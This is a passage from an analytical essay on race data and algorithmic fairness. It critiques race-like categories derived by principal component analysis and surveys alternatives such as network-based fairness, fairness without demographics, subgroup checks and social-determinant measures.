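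The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports that nearly 150,000 comments had arrived when the comment period closed on November 2, and that most were opposed. Forty-five House Republicans wrote in support and 153 House Democrats wrote in opposition. The House Oversight Democrats (2026) argue that the government needs the data to identify and combat discrimination, and MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, says it relies on census figures to investigate and win voting rights cases. Such comments come from people who feel strongly, so they do not measure public opinion.

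The rule is still a proposal. The administration must report its planned census topics to Congress by April 1, 2027. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026) notes that lawsuits are likely and that a new president could reverse the plan in 2029. The administration has also given agencies more time, until September 2029, to adopt the racial categories approved in 2024, which add a Middle Eastern or North African box and merge the questions on race and Hispanic origin.

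### Losing the evidence and keeping the category

Lin uses the term "race-conscious data" for information, digital or not, that lets a society communicate racial identity. Lin sorts views on such data into six political positions, from "liberal data guardians" to "white nationalists". Separating "libertarians" from "colorblind regressives" is helpful because a person may oppose racial records for fear of surveillance without denying that discrimination exists. However, some of the names also pass judgement, and few people who favour colour-blind law would accept "regressive".

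Lin imagines a Louisiana suburb where mostly non-white tenants live beside a polluter and white tenants live in cleaner buildings. The local realtors' association attributes the pattern to class and income. With records of tenants' race and income, a researcher could check this by comparing Black and white tenants who earn the same. Without those records, residents would still see who lived where, but nobody could tell whether the association's explanation was true.

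French law has long restricted the collection of data on race and ethnic origin. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use facts such as birthplace but could not rest on ethnic origin or race. To study police checks, the national rights ombudsman surveyed more than 5,000 people and asked how they thought others saw them. In the results, published in 2017, 80 percent of the young men who said others took them for Black or Arab reported a police check in the previous five years, compared with 16 percent of the other respondents. These figures are self-reported, and the comparison group includes women and older people, whom the police check less often. Still, the young men knew what race others took them for, although they had never been asked about it on an official form.

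## Grouping people by measured segregation instead of race

Benthall and Haynes think a fairness constraint could replace racial labels with race-like categories, which a program derives from the traits that separate people in a particular city or social network. A lender could use these categories as A and avoid having to choose between ignoring racial inequality and relying on racial labels. Benthall and Haynes sketched the method but did not implement or test it, and nobody else seems to have published an implementation. Some arithmetic still shows where it would work and where it would fail.

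### From traits to groups

The program starts with yes-or-no data on each person's phenotype, class and national origin. For each tract, it counts the residents with each trait and puts the totals in one row. Here is an invented city with four tracts of 100 residents each.

| Tract | Dark skin | Low income | Foreign-born grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Northwest | 10 | 40 | 30 |
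| Southeast | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Southwest | 80 | 60 | 30 |

Next, the program runs a principal component analysis, a standard way to find the weighted combination of columns that varies most from row to row, called the first principal component. In this city its weights are about 0.96 for dark skin, 0.28 for low income and 0.01 for a foreign-born grandparent. Dark skin has the largest weight because the tracts differ most in skin colour. Low income has some weight because poorer tracts tend to have more dark-skinned residents.

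Each resident's score is the sum of the weights for the traits they have. A dark-skinned resident with a low income scores 1.24, a dark-skinned resident with a higher income 0.96, and a light-skinned resident with a low income 0.28. The analyst then picks a cutoff and divides residents into two groups, those who score above it and everyone else. The lender can apply a fairness criterion such as demographic parity to these groups.

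Benthall and Haynes do not explain how to choose the cutoff, although it can completely change the result. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first group contains everyone with dark skin, which is close to a racial category. With a cutoff of 1.1, it contains only dark-skinned people who are also poor, so the constraint no longer covers a dark-skinned applicant with a good salary, who may still face prejudice.

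For a social network, each row stands for a pair of connected people instead of a tract, and the program adds their traits together. The remaining steps are the same.

The score does not use the person's own address, so a dark-skinned woman who lives in the northeast belongs to the same group as dark-skinned people in the south. A lender who used postcodes as a proxy would group her with her mostly light-skinned neighbours. The categories also adapt to new data, unlike census categories, which remain until officials remove them. If income began to separate people more than skin colour did, the weights would change the next time the program ran. But the analysis produces a first component from almost any data, including data from a city where people chose their homes at random. The lender would therefore need to set a minimum level of segregation and stop using the groups below it.

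### Common traits and segregated traits

A more serious problem is that principal component analysis looks for variance, which is not the same as segregation. If all tracts have the same population, a trait's variance between tracts is:

variance = p(1 − p) × S

Here p is the share of the population with the trait. S measures how segregated the trait is, from 0 if every tract has the same share to 1 if everyone or no one in each tract has the trait. If the traits are uncorrelated between tracts, the first component is the trait with the largest variance.

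Suppose half the city's residents rent their homes. Renters make up 75 percent of the residents in half the tracts and 25 percent in the others, so S is 0.25 and the variance is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. A minority of 5 percent lives completely apart, with an S of 1, but its variance is only 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Because the variance for renters is higher, the program would group people by whether they rent and miss the minority entirely. It would do the same with a minority of 13 percent, roughly the Black share of the American population, if that minority's S were 0.5, because its variance would be 0.057.

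Racial groups have an advantage here because they usually differ in several traits at once. If skin colour and ancestry both pick out the same 5 percent, a component that combines them has a variance of 2 × 0.0475 = 0.095, which is higher than the variance for renting. But an analyst could give class the same advantage by adding columns for income and car ownership. The groups therefore depend partly on how many columns the analyst includes for each kind of trait.

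The network version has a worse problem. The variance of the sum for a pair of connected people is:

variance = 2σ²(1 + ρ)

Here σ² is the trait's variance among individuals, p(1 − p), and ρ is its correlation between connected people, which for a yes-or-no trait equals the assortativity coefficient. Complete segregation raises ρ from 0 to 1, so it can only double the variance. Suppose one column records a coin toss for each person. The tosses are unrelated to who knows whom, so ρ is 0 and the variance is 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. For the completely segregated 5 percent minority, the variance is only 2 × 0.0475 × 2 = 0.19. The program would divide people by the coin toss unless the completely segregated minority exceeded about 15 percent of the population.

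An analyst can correct both versions by dividing each trait's variance by p(1 − p), its variance among individuals. This leaves S for tracts and 2(1 + ρ) for ties, so the more segregated trait has the larger variance. The divisor must be the variance among individuals. Standard software can rescale columns by their variance between rows, but that would give every trait a variance of 1 and remove the information about segregation. Benthall and Haynes write only that each tract's totals should be "normalized", without specifying which variance to use.

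The drawback of the correction is that a group's size no longer affects its score. If all of a city's students lived in one tract that contained nobody else, being a student would score as high as belonging to a completely segregated minority of 100,000 people. In a network, two cousins with a rare ancestry who know only each other would also get the highest possible score. The analyst could exclude very rare traits, but that might exclude a small minority that needs protection. The correction is still worth making because the uncorrected method does not reliably measure segregation.

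### Checking the groups against race

Benthall and Haynes suggest testing the method on a population whose racial labels are known and checking how well the components match the labels. They accept that a poor match would support the criticism that the method does not address racial inequality. But they would welcome finding a previously unrecognised segregated group, as a sign of discrimination without a political name. Segregation alone does not justify that inference, since renters may live near each other only because that is where the flats are.

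A close match between the groups and racial categories would cause a different problem, because the lender would be using race under another name, with much the same risk of reification. The method is most useful somewhere in between, where the groups include most people who face racial disadvantage but can change as segregation changes. Testing for this would require racial labels from one sample of people, far fewer than if the lender stored a label for every applicant.

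*Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (KM and Jain, 2026) is the closest recent work in technique. Principal component analysis can compress data by keeping only a few components, which loses more information from the records of people who don't fit the majority's pattern. KM and Jain search for the division into two groups with the largest difference in this loss. Their program moves one person at a time to the other group and keeps the move if the difference grows. In data on university students, the division mostly followed features of institutions and courses that KM and Jain interpret as signs of socioeconomic disadvantage, with gender a weaker factor. They then pass the two groups to an existing fairness method.

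This shows that a program can find groups and pass them to a fairness method, but the groups may have nothing to do with segregation. KM and Jain also list the features that distinguish the two groups, a step missing from the race-like categories approach, so that a person can judge whether the program has found a recognisable minority or only a quirk of data collection.

### The objections of Hanna and colleagues

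Hanna and colleagues first object that race still has power even though societies invented it. People mentally sort each other by race, and institutions are built around it, so replacing race with a race-like measure "sidesteps the problem". An employer who rejects a Black applicant is reacting to race as he perceives it, whatever her score on a component. The mobility study by Chetty and colleagues supports this objection, because it found a gap between Black and white men who grew up on the same block.

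The best reply is to use the two kinds of group for different purposes. A lender could apply its constraint to race-like groups and let an outside auditor compare the results by race once a year. The audit would show whether the constraint was missing racial discrimination. The auditor would still need racial labels, but the lender would not.

Hanna and colleagues also argue that the right measure of race depends on the context. Groups based on residential segregation may make little sense in a study of courts, schools or employment. This criticism is partly unfair to Benthall and Haynes, who also propose a version based on networks, and an analyst could replace census tracts with schools or workplaces. A school district would then find the traits that separate pupils between its schools. Hanna and colleagues also praise the attempt to fit the measure to a particular inequality. The method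 is harder to adapt to criminal justice, because what matters there is often how a police officer perceives one person, and it is unclear what would replace the tract.

Their remaining objection is that people will interpret race-like groups as race. This is the most serious objection, because the categories were invented to avoid reification. Geneticists warn that genetic ancestry is not race or ethnicity, but customers of ancestry-testing companies interpret their results that way anyway. A manager who saw a weight of 0.96 for dark skin would probably do the same. The lender could hide the groups from its staff, but then the people in them could not find out about them or object, which is the problem Phan and Wark see in unnamed categories. It seems better to publish the weights with the city and date, so that readers see a measurement of where people lived that year. An experiment could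 test whether readers would interpret the weights that way.

### Photographs and family trees

The method replaces one sensitive column with several. Public Books' *Understanding Race with AI*, which later restates the proposal, suggests that facial analysis software could identify phenotype from driver's licence photographs and that genealogical databases could supply ancestry. It adds language to the list of traits and assumes that institutions would update the data regularly. The article acknowledges that someone could misuse such data but argues that fairness requires more of it.

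That answer is right about auditing in general, but it does not justify this collection. Anyone who stole a file with every resident's face, ancestry and income could work out most people's race and much else. In Benthall and Haynes's own terms, the exposure threat would be greater than with a racial label. Using software to classify someone's skin as dark from a photograph is also close to ascription, even if nobody calls the result race. Lighting or the camera can affect the result.

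Public Books also presents the approach as a way to ease political conflict over affirmative action, since the categories would change with conditions and favour no fixed group. American law makes this doubtful because, as Hanna and colleagues note, it protects colour and national origin as well as race. A lender that grouped applicants by skin colour and ancestry could therefore face the same lawsuit as one that used race. In Europe, the rules on sensitive data would probably cover this information.

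### Using a network without forming groups

*Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (Liu et al., 2023), like the network version, relies on the fact that similar people tend to know each other, but it doesn't divide people into groups. Its method uses the pattern of ties to estimate how similar each pair of people is. For each person, it then averages everyone's outcomes, giving more weight to people similar to that person. If these averages differ widely, some part of the network is receiving less than the rest.

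They tested the measure on four networks for which they knew a relevant trait, but the program did not use that trait. For the first two networks, they gave all the good outcomes to certain groups, then had the program spread them out by changing as few outcomes as possible. For the other two, both music services, the program adjusted how often each user would see each recommendation.

| Network | Trait | Assortativity (r) | Result |
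|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | Party | 0.81 | Inequality index fell from 0.85 to 0.04, with 32% of outcomes changed |
| Emails at a research institution | Department | 0.72 | Index fell from 2.45 to 0.09, with 29% of outcomes changed |
| Last.fm users in Asia | Country | 0.90 | Better than equalizing across individuals, worse than using the labels |
| Deezer users in Europe | Gender | 0.02 | No better than equalizing across individuals |

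The method targets the link between sorting and disparity, and the Deezer result shows that it works only when sorting is strong. None of the network data included race, although Liu and Usunier cite research finding that race and ethnicity are among the strongest influences on whom people know.

Other influences on friendship can distort the measure. Liu and Usunier derive limits on this error for two groups of equal size, under further simplifying assumptions. If other traits influence friendships as strongly as the one that matters, and 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other receive a good outcome, the true value of their index is 0.04. The measured value could be anywhere from 0.01, which corresponds to rates of 55 and 45 percent, to 0.28, which corresponds to about 76 and 24 percent. An auditor could therefore use the measure as a warning but not report it as the size of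 a racial gap.

They reject the simpler approach of first dividing the network into communities, partly because it could reveal memberships that people want to keep private. It also failed in one of their experiments on spreading information through a blog network. The program wrongly created some small, disconnected communities, and trying to reach all of them left the two parties very unequal. Their own approach forms no groups, so it largely avoids the objection that people will interpret the groups as races. However, it requires access to a social network, which Facebook has but a bank usually doesn't.

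### Protecting whoever the model serves worst

Other methods focus on errors rather than segregation. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error, so a small group has little influence. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of users. A model with an error rate of 5 percent for the majority and 40 percent for the minority averages 8.5 percent. Another with rates of 8 and 15 percent averages 8.7 percent, so ordinary training would choose the first model.

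*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a training method in which the analyst specifies only the size of the smallest group to protect. The method ignores people the model already serves well and gives extra weight to the largest errors. The paper proves that this limits the average error of every group of at least that size, whoever its members are.

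The research focused particularly on feedback, in which users who get poor service leave and the next model learns only from those who stay. In a simulation with two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, ordinary training served one group steadily worse after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the new method kept its accuracy at about 80 percent. The method acts on both disparity and its effect on the next model's data, like the models of predictive policing.

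To test the method on people, Hashimoto and colleagues paid online workers to copy tweets using autocomplete software. Each worker received tweets in either African American or standard American English. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate who would keep using the software over time. For the African American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would continue from 70 to 85 percent, while the other group did slightly worse. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they copied, so the results may not show how its speakers would react.

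Hashimoto and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination. Many of the allocation systems that matter most to the cycle make these kinds of decisions.

Another weakness is that some large errors come from faulty records. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by training two models against each other. One makes the predictions, and the other learns which patterns in people's data go with the first model's mistakes. The first is then trained to make fewer mistakes for people who fit those patterns. Random errors in the records have less influence because they follow no such pattern.

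They tested the method on data about income, law school admissions and COMPAS defendants. They removed race and sex before training and used them only to check the results. In all three datasets, the model ranked people in the worst-served group more accurately than earlier methods did, and overall accuracy improved in two. But the method worked less well when the recorded outcomes contained errors, which matters for COMPAS because its data records arrests rather than crimes.

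Neither approach would have corrected the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a search for the group with the largest prediction errors would have found little to correct. These methods can reduce a disparity that comes from prediction errors, but they don't help when developers have chosen the wrong thing to predict.

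*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) returns to forming groups but has the program learn them while training a model for each one. It proves that the loss from not using the true sensitive groups is limited by how much the learned groups differ from them. This limit is reassuring only if the difference is small, and a lender without racial labels cannot measure the difference.

### Checking many overlapping subgroups

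Michael Kearns and colleagues addressed a different weakness of racial labels. Equality between broad groups can hide inequality within them. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a loan.

| | Women approved | Men approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20 | 60 | 80 of 200 |
| White applicants | 60 | 20 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

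The lender satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex, yet it approves Black women and white men only a third as often as the others. Kearns and colleagues therefore check every subgroup that a chosen kind of rule can define. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply a similar idea to risk scores. If a model gives people a 70 percent chance of repaying, about 70 percent of them should repay, both overall and within every such subgroup.

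The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of traits. If a rule can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no traits, it can define 59,048 subgroups besides the whole population. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally very hard in the worst case, though practical search methods exist. Many subgroups will also contain too few people for a reliable comparison. Studying particular forms of oppression, as Wang recommends, helps because knowing how discrimination works gives researchers a reason to examine some subgroups before others.

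These methods act on disparity but leave ascription unchanged. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the methods need protected traits such as race among the model's inputs, so they do not solve the problem of missing labels. They could still weaken reification a little, because a chart with forty overlapping groups makes it harder to think of people as two natural kinds. An analyst could also run the same check on skin colour, income and ancestry without using the first principal component. That would find the small segregated minority that the component missed, if the group were large enough to test.

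### Measuring places instead of people

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, want researchers to measure the conditions people live in. They define a social determinant as a feature of a place or institution that results largely from social forces and does not depend on boundaries someone drew around the people it describes. School funding in a postcode area qualifies but the postcode itself does not, since a government can improve only the funding.

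They use census data on Black women in California to illustrate the difference that place makes. Median annual income was $38,000 for those in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A racial label gives all these women the same value. But the deprivation index is itself based partly on residents' incomes, so some of this pattern was inevitable.

Tang and colleagues' health data avoid that circularity. In one American hospital system, the average age at first breast cancer screening differed by more than three years between white women in the poorest areas and those in the richest, although the same guideline applied to everyone. In a simulation, giving the poor region the rich region's screening ages raised the number of early detections from about 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. The researchers do not claim that this proves what caused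 the delay.

Tang and colleagues also analyse a college that reserves places for minority applicants. A majority applicant from a poor region attended the same underfunded schools as minority neighbours but must compete for the remaining places, partly against better-prepared applicants from a rich region. The college may then require a higher score from this applicant than from a minority applicant in the rich region. They prove that this harm is more likely when the quota is larger and when the two regions are closer to equal. The proof assumes that, within a region, race makes no difference to how well prepared applicants are. This excludes discrimination inside a school, so the result supports measuring place as well as race, rather than instead of it.

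As a practical measure, they suggest Social Determinant Parity, which compares outcomes between more and less deprived areas. It acts on the link from sorting to disparity without requiring anyone to label individuals or collect photographs. For lenders, this is much simpler than using race-like categories. But if two areas had the same racial mix, a lender could refuse every Black applicant in both and still satisfy the measure.

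### Replacing race with particular traits

In *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) address ascription directly by asking researchers to stop using fixed racial categories. They argue that the usual American categories leave out people of mixed race and fit Europe badly. They recommend instead recording the traits that lead to discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality. Benthall and Haynes want to feed much the same traits into their program, but Doh, Höltgen and colleagues want people to choose which ones matter, with researchers, affected communities and experts in the field deciding together.

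This approach has clear advantages over using the first principal component. A community that has experienced discrimination over language can ask for language to count, even if few people speak its language, and nobody would propose choosing at random. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality would also have been easier to detect with a record of nationality than with American racial categories.

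The evidence for dropping racial categories everywhere is weaker. Doh and colleagues present a position and a research agenda but don't test them. Howell and Emerson found that self-chosen racial categories explained more inequality than the other measures they compared, so a researcher who recorded only skin tone might understate inequality. In the United States, it seems wiser to record the particular traits alongside the racial label, while in countries without official racial statistics the traits may be the better starting point.

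### Integration as the objective

Besides proposing new groups, Benthall and Haynes want designers to make social integration the purpose of a system, "based on similar treatment of segregated populations". But using race-like categories to equalize treatment can address disparity without reducing segregation. If a bank approves mortgages at equal rates for two groups and every borrower buys a house in their own group's district, the bank satisfies demographic parity and the city remains as segregated as before.

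To make integration the objective, a designer would put a measure of segregation into the quantity that the system minimizes:

total cost = ordinary cost + λ × D

Here D is the dissimilarity index, and λ sets how much extra cost the system accepts to reduce it. Suppose the earlier two-tract city, where 80 to 20 splits give a D of 0.6, has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white residents, and a housing agency has homes for 100 people. If the agency used them to move 50 Black and 50 white residents into the tract where the other group is the majority, each group would be split 75 to 25 and D would fall to 0.5. If it filled the homes in order of application, D might not change at all.

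If the agency used race-like categories to calculate D, it would have to keep them fixed while it measured progress. Otherwise the categories could change from skin colour to income between calculations, and D could fall although nobody had moved. The agency would also need the families' consent. Some people value living near relatives, a church or shops that serve their community, and a system that measured only D would count their choice as a harm.

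No machine-learning system seems to have combined race-like categories with an objective of this kind. Meta's Variance Reduction System comes closest among deployed systems, but it relies on estimated race, and nobody has measured whether it changes where people live.

Governments have pursued integration with much simpler rules. Since 1989, Singapore has limited the share of each ethnic group in every block and neighbourhood of public housing, where most residents live. When the Chinese share of a block reaches the limit, a Malay or Indian owner there cannot sell to a Chinese buyer, which leaves fewer potential buyers and can lower the price. The policy acts directly on sorting, but it strengthens ascription because every buyer must have an official ethnic label.

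The school district in Berkeley, California, assigns elementary school places without labelling individual children by race. Since 2004 it has rated areas of a few blocks by residents' income and education and by the share of children of colour. Every child in an area gets the same rating, and the district tries to give each school a similar mix of ratings. In 2007 the Supreme Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that had considered individual children's race, but a California appeals court upheld Berkeley's plan two years later. The district still needs racial counts for each area, so somebody has to record people's race.
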